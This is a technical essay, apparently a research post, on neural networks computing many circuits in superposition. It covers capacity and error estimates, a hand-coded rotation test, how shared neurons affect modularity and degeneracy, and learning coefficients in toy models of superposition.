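The construction divides the D neurons into d groups of D/d. It places the copies of every circuit's first neuron in the first group, the copies of the second neuron in the second group, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a large neuron, which matters because they are often active together. To ensure that any two circuits share at most one large neuron for each circuit neuron, the construction spaces the S copies evenly within a group and chooses the spacings so that two circuits with different spacings overlap at most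 once. It also reshuffles the assignment at every layer so that circuits don't keep sharing neurons with the same other circuits.

More copies give more protection but make it harder to keep the circuits apart. A group has (D/d)(D/d − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 of them, and no two circuits can use the same pair. So with T circuits, S(S − 1) can be at most (D/d)(D/d − 1)/T.

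The construction assumes that all activations of an inactive circuit are zero, and that a little noise in them still leaves its next activations at zero. The inactive circuit's neurons then receive inputs on the flat part of the ReLU, where a little noise has no effect. If only inactive circuits use a large neuron, it outputs exactly zero, so noise can get through only on neurons that at least one active circuit uses.

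### How errors spread

Error on inactive circuits comes mainly from overlap with active ones. Two circuits share a neuron with probability about S²d/D, and when they do, 1/S of one circuit's signal appears in the other. The mean squared overlap between two circuits is therefore about d/D, whatever S is. With z circuits active at once, the typical error on an inactive circuit is about √(zd/D).

This error then returns to the active circuits. In the next layer, each active circuit shares neurons with many inactive ones. Their weights are still in the matrix, so they write their noise onto those neurons. Summing over T circuits multiplies the noise by √(Td/D), which gives a typical error on the active circuits of

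√(Td/D) · √(zd/D) = √(zT)·d/D

This propagation error is the largest error in the network. It accumulates in the active circuits and reaches about √(l − 1) times its initial size by layer l. The noise in inactive circuits doesn't accumulate, because the flat part of the ReLU removes it at each layer.

Interference can also switch a neuron on or off at the wrong time. This adds no error beyond the other two, because the estimates for them already treat every neuron an active circuit uses as on. When interference turns such a neuron off, the resulting error is smaller than the noise already included in the estimate.

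The propagation error first appears in layer 2. In the first layer, the network can place its inputs so that each circuit's first multiplication by its weights is free of interference. Later layers must use the previous layer's outputs as they are. Experiments on networks with only one computational layer therefore miss the propagation error, which is the largest.

Each circuit can use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. Neurons can still be active often. In GPT-2, neurons in these layers are active about 20 per cent of the time, far more often than in the construction. Two ReLUs can form the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, so it blocks small disturbances even when both neurons are on.

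### How many circuits fit

For the typical error to stay well below a signal of 1, T must be well below D²/(zd²). Requiring every circuit to work on every input is more demanding. There are about T^z ways to choose which z circuits are active, and the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) times the typical size. Taking log n to be about z log T, the largest error is about

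√(2z log T) · √(zT)·d/D

Setting this to a constant gives a limit on T of order D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. Separate modules allow only D/d circuits. Doubling the width D therefore doubles the number of circuits that fit in separate modules but roughly quadruples the number that can fit in superposition.

The T circuits have about Td² weights per layer in total, and the large network has D², so the limit means that the circuits together can't have more parameters than the network that holds them. Apollo Research describes this as there being no superposition in parameter space. Although a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, a network can't carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters. In the construction, the large network's parameter vector is a sum of one vector per circuit, and the number of such vectors can't exceed the dimension of the space.

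Each operation takes some number of bits to specify, and the network can't hold more information than its parameters do, so the number of parameters limits how many independent circuits it can run. Adler and Shavit's counting bound rests on the same reasoning, so a better construction would be unlikely to beat this limit by more than logarithmic or constant factors. Circuits that share structure take less information to specify, so more of them could fit. The limit also affects how complex a solution in superposition is, because sharing neurons doesn't reduce the number of parameters that independent circuits need.

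### An example with 1,000 neurons

A network with layers of D = 1,000 neurons can hold 250 circuits of width d = 4 in separate modules. In this example, it instead holds T = 500 circuits, with S = 5 copies of each circuit neuron and z = 2 circuits active at once.

Together, the 500 circuits have 2,000 neurons per layer. With five copies of each of these neurons, every circuit occupies 20 of the large network's 1,000 neurons, and every large neuron serves ten circuits. Any two circuits overlap with probability of about S²d/D = 0.1, so each circuit overlaps with about 50 others, by 1/S = 0.2 in each case.

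When two circuits are active, about 100 others share neurons with one of them and pick up an error of about 0.2 for a signal of 1. The rest pick up none, so the typical error over all inactive circuits is √0.008, or about 0.09. In the next layer, an active circuit has about 50 neighbours, of which about ten carry an error of 0.2. If the circuits' weights neither amplify nor shrink the error, each of the ten passes a fifth of its error, or 0.04, to the active circuit. With random signs, these contributions add up to √10 · 0.04, or about 0.13. The formula √(zT)·d/D gives the same result.

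The typical error grows to about 0.18 in layer 3 and 0.25 in layer 5. The worst error in layer 2, over all 124,750 ways to choose two active circuits out of 500, is about 0.63. With about 1,100 circuits, this worst error would reach 1, the size of the signal. The limit D²/(z²d²) is 15,625 for this network, but it leaves out logarithms and constants, which matter a great deal at this width.

Superposition helps more in wider networks. With d and z unchanged, the following numbers of circuits give the same typical error of 0.13 in layer 2.

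| Layer width D | Separate modules | Circuits in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,000,000 |

The worst error also grows with the number of circuits, T, but only slowly, because it depends on T only through log T. Even at a width of 1,000, the 500 circuits have a total of 8,000 weights per layer, while each weight matrix has a million entries, so most of the capacity for weights goes unused.

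### A test with hand-coded weights

These estimates assume that errors stay small enough for inactive neurons to remain off. A December 2025 test checked this with a network whose weights came from the construction, not from training. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, with six copies of each circuit neuron.

Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row, but only if an on-indicator was 1. The indicator suppresses noise in inactive circuits, which a plain rotation would pass on at full size because it has no flat region. When the indicator is 1, the circuit adds 1 to each rotated coordinate before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards, so the coordinate passes through. When it is 0, the circuit subtracts 1 before the ReLU, and the output is zero.

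Two of the four neurons in each circuit carry the on-indicator to the next layer. Together they output 0 for any value below 0.25 and 1 for any value above 0.75, which removes errors smaller than 0.25. With a single ReLU, an error could double at every layer.

The rotation circuits all compute the on-indicator with the same weights, so their errors could add up systematically instead of cancelling. The original construction had assumed that different circuits' weights are uncorrelated, so it had to be changed. The revised version embeds the average of the circuits' weights separately, through a matrix balanced so that the interference between circuits averages to zero. Only each circuit's difference from the average goes through the sum over circuits. The test also exposed an unstated condition that the earlier version had already needed. An active circuit must not amplify its own noise,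 because in a deep enough network even a tiny error would then overwhelm the signal.

The vectors had length 1, so a circuit with an error of 1 or more does no better than guessing the average vector. On average, the circuits beat that baseline for the first three of the five rotations, and for the first four when only one circuit was active. But every one of the 557 circuits beat it for only the first two rotations when one circuit was active, and for only the first rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one circuit did not beat the baseline even on the first rotation.

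The predictions matched the measurements while errors were small. Deeper in the network, the mean squared error grew faster than the predicted linear rate. Once errors on the on-indicators of inactive circuits passed 0.25, neurons that should have been off switched on. These neurons let more noise through, which switched on more neurons, and the errors kept compounding.

More error correction would probably let the circuits run for more layers. A network could also set aside some neurons to carry the on-indicators from the first layer to the last without recomputing them. That works only if the same circuits stay active throughout, as they did in this test. In a real network, the circuits a later layer needs probably depend on what earlier layers compute.

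The construction behaved as predicted when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, that means fewer than 250 circuits, the number that would fit on separate neurons. The example with 500 circuits has a value of 0.008, above this threshold, so its error of 0.13 is better read as the theoretical value before any inactive neurons switch on. If the same threshold holds at a width of 10,000, the construction would work reliably with up to 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as separate modules allow.

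## Does sharing neurons destroy the degeneracy that modules provide?

The example network with 1,000 neurons holds 500 circuits, twice as many as separate modules would allow, because each neuron is part of ten circuits. The modularity argument applies to parts that barely interact, but these circuits can interact through every neuron they share. Superposition might therefore remove the free directions that favour modules. The numerical examples below are illustrations, not published results.

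### What happens to each source of free directions

Sharing neurons most reduces the freedom in the weights that comes from linearly dependent activations. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons feeds another layer of 100, with 10,000 weights between them, and the first layer represents 40 features. Its activations span at most 40 dimensions. Each of the 60 missing dimensions leaves 100 weights free, for a total of 6,000. If the layer instead represents 300 features whose directions are spread over the whole space, the activations can span all 100 dimensions and leave none of these weights free.

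The degeneracy disappears when there are enough features to span the whole activation space. Polysemantic neurons alone don't remove it. Forty features that each spread over all 100 neurons still span only 40 dimensions, so the 6,000 weights stay free.

A loss cutoff could restore some of the lost degeneracy. At a cutoff of 0.0001, a direction counts as free if the root-mean-square activation along it is at most 0.01. If each of the 300 features has strength 1 when present, the mean square activation along a typical direction is three times the fraction of inputs on which a given feature appears. A typical direction is therefore free only if each feature appears on fewer than one in 30,000 inputs. But if each feature matters to the output about as much as its strength suggests, deleting one that rare would add only about 0.00003 to the loss, and the network could lose three of them within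 the same cutoff. So the weights become free only when the features hardly matter to the loss.

The example network is far from this point. Each neuron is shared by ten circuits, each active on 0.4 per cent of inputs, so the neuron is on for about 4 per cent of inputs. If it outputs 1 when on, its root-mean-square activation is about 0.2, or 20 times the threshold.

Superposition can also remove the degeneracy that comes from dependent Jacobians. In the layer with 40 features, up to 2,400 more weights can be free if the rest of the network depends on only 40 combinations of the later layer's inputs. In superposition, different circuits depend on different combinations, and the 500 circuits in the example depend on up to 2,000 in total, enough to fill all 1,000 dimensions.

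Sharing removes the freedom of synchronised neurons for a different reason, which is that they no longer switch on and off together. The five copies of a circuit neuron would always switch together if no other circuit used them. When they are shared, each copy also fires for nine other circuits, and any two copies have only one circuit in common. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for nearly synchronised neurons, where mixing their weights raises the loss in proportion to the mean squared activity on which they disagree. For any two copies here, 18 circuits switch on one without the other, each on 0.4 per cent of inputs, which gives a mean square of about 0.07, far above a cutoff of 0.0001.

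Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, have a similar freedom. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, each head whose attention pattern matches another's on all the data can add 2d² free directions, where d is the head's dimension, or 8,192 when d is 64. Heads that serve several circuits would lose this freedom if the circuits need different attention patterns.

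Sharing neurons doesn't always break synchronisation, however. The hand-coded network in *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) uses circuits of four neurons that are all on when the circuit is active and all off otherwise. The construction divides the large network's neurons into four groups and gives each circuit the same positions in every group. The four neurons at a given position therefore serve the same circuits and, without noise, switch together. Each set of four has up to 16 free directions, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has up to 4,000, the same number that 250 separate circuits of this kind would have.

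This is because all the circuits have this freedom. If only one circuit on a neuron can mix its weights without changing its output, the same change disrupts the others. Sharing neurons therefore removes freedom that only one circuit has, but can preserve freedom that all of them have.

### From exactly free to approximately free

Sharing neurons can also remove a free direction inside a circuit. Suppose circuit A has a spare activation that its own later layers ignore. If A had its own neurons, the weights that produce this activation could change without affecting the output. But when A shares neurons, the activation is spread over five large neurons that other circuits also read, so changing those weights can affect the output through the other circuits.

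If the spare activation changes by δ, a neighbouring circuit B that shares one of these neurons receives an error of δ/5. The flat part of the ReLU removes this error when B is inactive, but B's output shifts by about 0.2δ when it is active. The direction is no longer exactly free, but its effect on the average loss is small because A and B are rarely active together.

In the pentagon from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, overlap between feature directions can affect the loss even when only one feature is present. The network's output depends only on the lengths of the five feature directions and the angles between them, so rotating all five together changes nothing. Turning one direction by 10 degrees changes its overlap with its two neighbours from 0.31 each to 0.47 and 0.14. If the network's bias just cancels an overlap of 0.31, a feature that is present alone now causes a false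 signal of up to 0.16 in one neighbour's output. The resulting change in the loss therefore shrinks in proportion to how often single features appear, not how often two appear together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the same problem in terms of weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If two layers each hold features in superposition, the connections between the features must overlap too. The effective weights between features are therefore a mixture of real connections and what they call interference weights, which are a by-product of superposition and generally do not reduce the loss.

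Their simplest network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2 per cent of the time. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The real weights were large in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The network can therefore work with many patterns of interference, which looks like degeneracy.

This tolerance doesn't translate directly into free directions, because the 10,000 effective weights between features come from only 2,000 trained numbers. Changing the 20 numbers in one feature's vector changes all of its interference weights at once, and also its real weight unless the vector's length stays the same. Two training runs that end in different places also don't show that a continuous path of equally good settings connects them. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

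### Circuits can be separate when neurons are not

The main reply to the objection is that modules need not be groups of neurons, because the choice of coordinates affects which parts look separate. For example, if features are only rotated relative to the neurons, rotating the coordinates to match separates them completely.

No rotation can do this for circuits in superposition, because the 500 circuits have 2,000 neurons between them and a layer with 1,000 dimensions can't give each neuron its own perpendicular direction. Bushnaq and colleagues assign every activation direction to one module, so their argument doesn't cover this case as it stands. They suggest that a better description of activations might need an overcomplete basis, one with more directions than dimensions, and that this could connect their framework to superposition.

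Parameter space has much more room, since each matrix in the example network has a million weights and the circuits have only 8,000 in total. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives a small example based on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The features overlap in the layer's activations, but each has its own column of the weight matrix, so the circuits share dimensions without sharing weights. The network uses a column only when its feature is present, and removing the other columns barely affects the output.

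*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) distinguishes superposed features from superposed circuits, which share some weights or, more generally, have parameter vectors that are not perpendicular. It argues that real circuits are probably superposed, because requiring perpendicular parameter vectors would limit how many circuits a network can hold. It produces superposed circuits by training a network with ten inputs and five hidden dimensions to output ten random mixtures of those inputs.

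The modularity argument also assumes that each module has its own parameters, which isn't true of overlapping circuits. If two circuits use the same weight, changing it for one also changes it for the other.

In the example network, this overlap is small. Each weight of a small circuit occupies 25 positions in the large matrix, one for each combination of five copies in one layer and five in the next. Two circuits can share a position only if they share neurons in both layers. Because the construction reshuffles the circuits between layers, only about 1 per cent of pairs do. Those pairs share one position in 25, so the cosine of the angle between their parameter vectors is at most 0.04. In activation space, about 10 per cent of pairs overlap, each pair by 0.2.

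This fits Apollo Research's observation that the large network's parameter vector is a sum of one vector per circuit. Parameter decomposition methods try to recover such a sum from a trained network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for example, looks for components that add up to the full set of parameters, with as few as possible needed on any one input. If modules exist in networks with superposition, it is more natural to look for them among components like these than among groups of neurons.

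Olah and colleagues doubt that a shared weight is always the sum of the weights its circuits need separately. In their example, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and each must be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, while adding the weights each circuit needs on its own would give 4. The shared weight therefore behaves more like the maximum of the two than their sum. Both circuits depend entirely on this weight, so changing it for one also changes it for the other.

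Circuits with perpendicular parameter vectors can still interact. Changing A's weights changes the activations on its neurons, and B takes input from some of those neurons, so B can be affected even though its own weights stay the same. Separate parameters are therefore not enough for the modularity argument, which also depends on how strongly activations leak between circuits.

### How much do the leaks cost?

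The modularity argument's formula for how much degeneracy a link removes gives a first estimate of the loss from sharing neurons. The estimate is in units of γ̃, the number of degrees of freedom that a link of strength 1 would remove. In the example network, each circuit shares neurons with about 50 others and picks up a fifth of each one's signal.

If all the circuits were always active, each link would have a strength of 0.2. At a cutoff of 0.0001, one link would reduce the degeneracy by 0.65γ̃, and the 50 links into a circuit would reduce it by about 32γ̃. This sum treats the links as independent, which is reasonable here because each comes from a different circuit. Adding up these totals over the whole network would overstate the loss, because each circuit's spare activation leaks into about 50 others and those links all constrain the same quantity.

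But only two of the 500 circuits are active on each input, so a given pair is active together on one input in 124,750. Because the loss averages over all inputs, the link's squared strength shrinks by that factor, from 0.04 to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The effective strength is the square root, about 0.0006. This is far below √ε, which is 0.01, so the link does not reduce the degeneracy.

The result depends on the cutoff ε. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the threshold √ε is 0.0001, less than the effective strength of 0.0006, so each link adds about 0.19γ̃ and 50 links add about 9γ̃. The table shows how much one link of strength 0.2 adds, depending on how often the two circuits are active together.

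| How often both circuits are active | Effective strength | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | 0.65γ̃ | 0.83γ̃ |
| 1 input in 10 | 0.063 | 0.40γ̃ | 0.70γ̃ |
| 1 input in 100 | 0.02 | 0.15γ̃ | 0.58γ̃ |
| 1 input in 250 | 0.013 | 0.05γ̃ | 0.53γ̃ |
| 1 input in 124,750 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.19γ̃ |

In general, a link of strength w does not reduce degeneracy at a cutoff of ε if the two circuits are active together on a share of inputs smaller than ε/w². For a link of strength 0.2 and a cutoff of 0.0001, that means fewer than one input in 400. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, it means fewer than one in four million.

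The learning coefficient is defined in the limit where ε goes to zero and every nonzero link counts in full, so by this measure interference destroys the degeneracy it affects. Interference can be small enough to ignore only when the cutoff ε is finite.

### Many small leaks at once

Checking the links one at a time is also not enough, because leaks that are each below the cutoff can exceed it together. The example network has about 12,500 pairs of circuits that share neurons. If one circuit in a pair changes its spare activation by 1, the leak into the other adds 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the loss. Over all the pairs, this adds 0.004, which is 40 times the cutoff of 0.0001. Each pair leaks in both directions, so if all 500 circuits make this change at once, the loss rises by 0.008.

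Changing only one circuit raises the loss by about 0.000016, well below the cutoff, so each of the 500 directions looks free when tested alone. They are not free together, because if all the circuits change by the same amount, each can change by only about 0.11 before the loss reaches the cutoff.

The volume of acceptable settings measures how much freedom this leaves. Suppose each circuit has one spare activation that could otherwise take any value between −1 and 1 relative to its trained value. At a cutoff of 0.0001, the leaks shrink the volume as much as removing about 160 of these 500 degrees of freedom would. The link-cost formula gives zero for the same case. The formal definition of the effective parameter count uses the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. Under that definition all 500 count, because the cutoff now limits how far they can move.

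These figures include only direct leaks between active circuits. In the example, propagation error, which reaches active circuits through idle ones, adds about four times as much squared error as the direct leaks. With both included, changing all 500 spare activations by 1 raises the loss by about 0.04, and the volume shrinks as if about 250 of the 500 degrees of freedom were lost.

A looser cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Even counting only direct leaks, the cutoff would have to be 0.008 to let every circuit change by 1. A circuit that failed completely would add about 0.004 to the loss, since it is active on 0.4 per cent of inputs and its output has size 1. With a cutoff of 0.008, the network could therefore lose two whole circuits and still count as the same solution.

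Tests of trained networks have the same problem. Olah and colleagues label a weight as real if removing it alone raises the loss by more than 0.0001. Thousands of weights labeled as interference could still matter when changed together.

A weight's size doesn't reliably distinguish real connections from interference either. In a second toy network, which stored 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to approximate a random set of connections between them, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise describes an observed weight between superposed features as a mixture of the intended connection and interference. A search for modules based on weight size could therefore cut real connections or keep accidental ones.

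### Why circuits may use only a few neurons

The example assumes that each circuit uses only 20 of the 1,000 neurons. If each circuit in a trained network instead used most of a layer, nearly every pair of circuits would interact. Linda Linsefors, who worked on the corrected construction, argues that the need to control noise prevents circuits from spreading this widely.

A neuron that is open to a circuit's signal also lets in noise. With two circuits active, the example network has about 40 neurons open, and the other 960 block noise from idle circuits. If every circuit used every neuron, all 1,000 would be open. Without noise suppression, the error would then grow at each layer by a factor of about 1.4 for 500 circuits and 2.8 for 2,000. Over ten layers, a factor of 1.4 multiplies the error by about 30.

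Linsefors therefore expects any method of computing in superposition over several layers to put each circuit on a small share of the neurons, unless the network has a very different way to remove noise. She thinks removing noise in a different way would be difficult with ordinary layers of neurons alone. Other operations in a transformer, such as those that rescale the activations, might help, but she has not studied them.

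In a small experiment, she also found that networks with one computational layer did not learn to connect each circuit to only a few neurons. They did when she added noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer would receive. She describes this evidence as preliminary. She trained the networks on mean squared error, which she thinks gives them little reason to keep different circuits apart.

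*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a related result for a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. The trained network represents its computations as a sparse code over neurons, similar to the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues use, but their analysis covers logical ANDs and this network computes ReLU functions. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds in networks with several layers, which Linsefors's argument is about.

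Using few copies of each circuit neuron also helps preserve modularity, because it concentrates the overlap between circuits in fewer pairs. The mean squared overlap stays the same, at about 0.004 in the example. With five copies, a circuit has about 50 links of strength 0.2. If the same total squared overlap were spread evenly over all 499 other circuits, each link would have a strength of about 0.063.

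The link-cost formula gives a lower total for the concentrated version. With circuits that are always active and a cutoff of 0.0001, the 50 strong links total 32γ̃ and the 499 weak ones about 200γ̃. With rarely active circuits and a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, the totals are about 9γ̃ and 31γ̃. The total squared leakage is the same in both versions, so concentrating it doesn't reduce the combined effect of moving every circuit at once. But in the concentrated version each circuit has no direct link to about 450 others, so its free directions can't affect them through shared neurons in that layer.

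### Networks near capacity

All these estimates assume that idle circuits stay off, which fails near capacity. The circuits in the rotation test block errors on an on-indicator only up to 0.25. In the example with five copies, an active circuit leaks 0.2 into the on-indicator of an idle neighbour, which is just small enough to be blocked. But an idle circuit that neighbours both active circuits receives 0.4, so its neurons switch on.

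Each idle circuit has about a 1 per cent chance of neighbouring both active circuits, so about five idle circuits neighbour both on a typical input. Their errors can set off the runaway growth found in the rotation test, where the fraction of neurons that were on rose with depth.

A leak from circuit A can now matter whenever A is on, even if its neighbour isn't needed, because the neighbour may be on too. In the worst case, the share of inputs on which the leak matters rises from one in 124,750 to one in 250. At a cutoff of 0.0001, the table then gives 0.05γ̃ of lost degeneracy per link, or about 2.5γ̃ for 50 links, compared with the earlier estimate of zero. At a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, it gives 0.53γ̃ per link, or about 26γ̃ for 50 links, compared with 9γ̃ before.

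Some directions are also flat only up to a limit. A leak of 0.2 into an idle circuit's on-indicator has no effect on the next layer, so A's indicator can grow by up to a quarter before an idle neighbour starts to switch on. Measuring the curvature at the trained solution would not reveal this limit, because the loss is flat there.

Wider networks can hold more circuits before idle ones start to switch on, and trained networks may be far from that point. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq reports early results from splitting the parameters of models such as GPT-2 Small into independent components. The simplest components found rarely outnumbered the neurons in a layer. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight, though he expects much wider models to hold more circuits relative to their neuron count. If he is right, cascades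 matter less in real networks than in the test.

### Correlated and dense circuits

Circuits that tend to be active together interact more than the random pairs in the example. If two neighbours are each active on one input in 250, and always at the same time, their link contributes 0.05γ̃ at a cutoff of 0.0001. If they are active together on a tenth of all inputs, it contributes 0.40γ̃. A few pairs like this can contribute more than thousands of pairs that are rarely active together. Putting such circuits on separate neurons removes the direct link between them, and the construction already does this for neurons within the same circuit.

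Circuits with similar weights cause a different problem, because their errors stop cancelling. In the example, the errors that reach an active circuit from its idle neighbours add up to about 0.13 with random signs, but to 0.4 if they all have the same sign. The revised construction for the rotation circuits avoids this with a balanced matrix, but the balance constrains the weights. A change in one circuit's weights that would have no effect in a separate module can upset the balance and let errors build up in the same direction across many circuits.

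Dense circuits, which are active on a large share of inputs, lose the protection of rarity. If a circuit is always active, its link to each neighbour counts whenever the neighbour is active, which in the example is one input in 250, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. If both are always active, they have the full link of 0.2. Dense circuits therefore fit the modularity argument best when they have their own neurons.

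The same applies when many circuits are active at once. Suppose 25 of the 500 are active on each input. Two given neighbours are then active together on about one input in 400, the rate at which their link starts to reduce degeneracy at a cutoff of 0.0001. But with 25 circuits active, the typical error on an active circuit is already about 0.45 of the signal, even if no idle circuits switch on. At this cutoff, interference would therefore spoil the computation before any single link noticeably reduced degeneracy.

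## Does superposition raise or lower the effective complexity of a solution?

Superposition can raise or lower the learning coefficient λ, depending on which solutions are compared. Interference uses up free directions, which suggests a higher λ, but this may not hold for every comparison. One can compare networks of the same size that represent different numbers of features, the same circuits on shared or separate neurons, or networks of different widths. Arguments about superposition and complexity tend to switch between these comparisons, even though they can give opposite answers.

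### One more feature in the same network

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated exact learning coefficients for a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions. It multiplies the input by a 2×6 matrix W, then by the transpose of W, adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU, so it has 12 weights and 6 biases. Each input contains exactly one feature, with a strength between 0 and 1, and the network has to reproduce the input.

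Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In low-loss solutions, the columns that the network uses point to the corners of a regular polygon.

| Solution | Features held | Effective parameter count | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

For these three solutions, λ is half the number of parameters that matter. Rotating all the columns together changes nothing, so every solution has at least one free direction. The pentagon has three more, all from the sixth feature. That feature's bias is negative and its output is always zero, so making the bias more negative has no effect. The two weights in its column can also change, as long as the column stays short enough for the other outputs' biases to block any overlap. That leaves 14 of the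 18 parameters, so λ is 7. The hexagon needs the sixth column and the sixth bias, so 17 parameters matter and λ rises by 3/2.

The middle row shows that λ isn't the number of features the network represents. In this solution, the sixth column is zero and the sixth bias is exactly 1/12, the average value of the sixth feature. Outputting this average lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.007. Any small change to the column or the bias raises the loss, so all three parameters (the column's two entries and the bias) matter, even though the network still represents only five features.

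Representing the sixth feature also makes the other five less accurate. In the pentagon, the missing feature accounts for 0.056 of the loss and each of the other five for about 0.0026. In the hexagon, each feature accounts for about 0.0080, three times as much as a represented feature in the pentagon. We would expect this if the hidden layer is already full, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models operate close to the capacity of their hidden layer.

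In a network of fixed size, holding more features in superposition raises λ. Holding more features also raises λ without superposition. In a linear network with d inputs, d outputs and a hidden layer of width r, λ is ½r(2d − r) when the network uses the whole hidden layer. With d = 100, going from 10 hidden dimensions to 11 raises λ from 950 to 1,039.5.

### How much data the sixth feature needs

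The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower per data point, but its learning coefficient λ is 1.5 higher. According to the free energy formula, Bayesian learning on n data points favours the hexagon once 0.02055n exceeds 1.5 log n, which happens at about 445 data points.

Chen and colleagues get 601 because they include a constant term from the prior, the probability of each parameter setting before any data. The hexagon needs longer columns than the pentagon (1.32 against 1.17) and larger biases, and their bell-shaped prior gives large parameters less probability. This adds another 2.75 units to the hexagon's free energy. When they sampled parameter settings from the Bayesian posterior, the most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points.

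The calculation omits a factor of one half, which makes the agreement between the predicted and observed values less clear. The paper defines the probability of an output as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f‖²), where x is the input and f is the network's reconstruction of it. The free energy should therefore contain half the squared error, but the calculation uses the full squared error. With the factor restored, the leading terms give about 1,010 data points and the version with the prior gives about 1,317. If the sampler used the probability as the paper defines it, the prediction is about twice the observed value.

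The omitted constants might explain the gap. The usual quadratic approximation to the free energy contributes −½ log 2π for every parameter that matters. For the hexagon's three additional parameters, this comes to −2.76, which nearly cancels the effect of the prior and brings the estimate back to about 1,010. Another constant depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and shallow curvature would lower the estimate further. The paper says that these lower-order terms are not well understood. Either way, the pentagon is preferred with little data and the hexagon with more.

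Representing a rare feature takes more data to justify. In this model every feature appears on a sixth of the inputs. If a feature appeared on one input in 1,000, representing it perfectly would reduce squared error by at most 0.00033 per input, and this would outweigh the added complexity of three more parameters only after about 100,000 data points. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the same dependence in models of text, where rarer pairs of neighbouring words add to the estimate of λ only when the sampler runs at a finer resolution.

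### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues also estimated λ while training the network with gradient descent. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ jumped at each drop. They call the two curves "opposing staircases". In one run the network represented three features, then four, then five. The step from four to five lowered the loss from 0.104 to 0.069 and raised λ by about 2.

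They started these runs close to a high-loss solution to make the steps easier to see, and only a minority of 30 random starts showed any steps. The estimator also gave impossible negative values for the most degenerate solutions, though it still ranked them correctly.

No gradient descent run went from the five-feature pentagon to the hexagon, even though the training set had 1,000 data points, more than enough for the hexagon to dominate in the Bayesian samples. Some runs moved instead to the pentagon with the constant guess, which has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the hexagon might be too far away in parameter space, or behind too high a barrier. Training can therefore end with less superposition than the free energy formula predicts.

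Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether changes in free energy predict how long such steps take. He trained 60 toy models of superposition and measured λ at 100 points in each run. The fitted trend sloped upward with one method of detecting the steps and downward with another, and he calls the experiment inconclusive.

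### A dimension for each feature

These results don't show whether a solution that represents six features in superposition is more complex than one that represents the same six features without it. Answering that requires a comparison with a wider network, which has six hidden dimensions instead of two. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but the model is simple enough to work it out by hand.

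The wider network has 36 weights and 6 biases, 42 parameters in total. It reproduces every input perfectly when each column has length 1, each bias is 0 and no two columns have a positive overlap. Negative overlaps are harmless because the ReLU turns the negative false signals they produce into zeros. The loss therefore depends only on the six lengths and the six biases, and λ is half their number, 6.

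The hexagon has a higher λ than the wider network, 8.5 against 6, although it has fewer than half as many parameters. In this example, interference raises λ by making the loss depend on the angles between features. Neighbouring columns in the hexagon are 60 degrees apart and overlap by 0.87. The bias of −0.62 removes most of this overlap but lets through a false signal of up to 0.25, so turning a column changes the loss. The 17 parameters that matter in the hexagon are six lengths, six biases and five angles.

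The result reverses if any two features can appear together. Negative overlaps then reduce the outputs of features that are present, so the wider network has to keep all 15 overlaps at zero, and its λ rises to 13.5. The narrow network's λ can't go above 8.5, because it has only 18 parameters and one of them is always free. If the features rarely appear together, which result applies depends on the loss cutoff. The wider network looks simpler at a coarse cutoff, where the 15 overlaps are nearly free, and more complex at a fine one.

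### What extra width costs

When a network is wider than its function requires, the extra neurons raise λ by less than their number of weights would suggest. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as swish, which is similar to ReLU.

Suppose a network has 10 inputs and 10 outputs, and its function needs 10 hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron has 20 weights, so the necessary neurons contribute 200 effective parameters.

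| Hidden neurons | Nominal parameters | Upper limit on the effective count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 |
| 30 | 600 | 350 |

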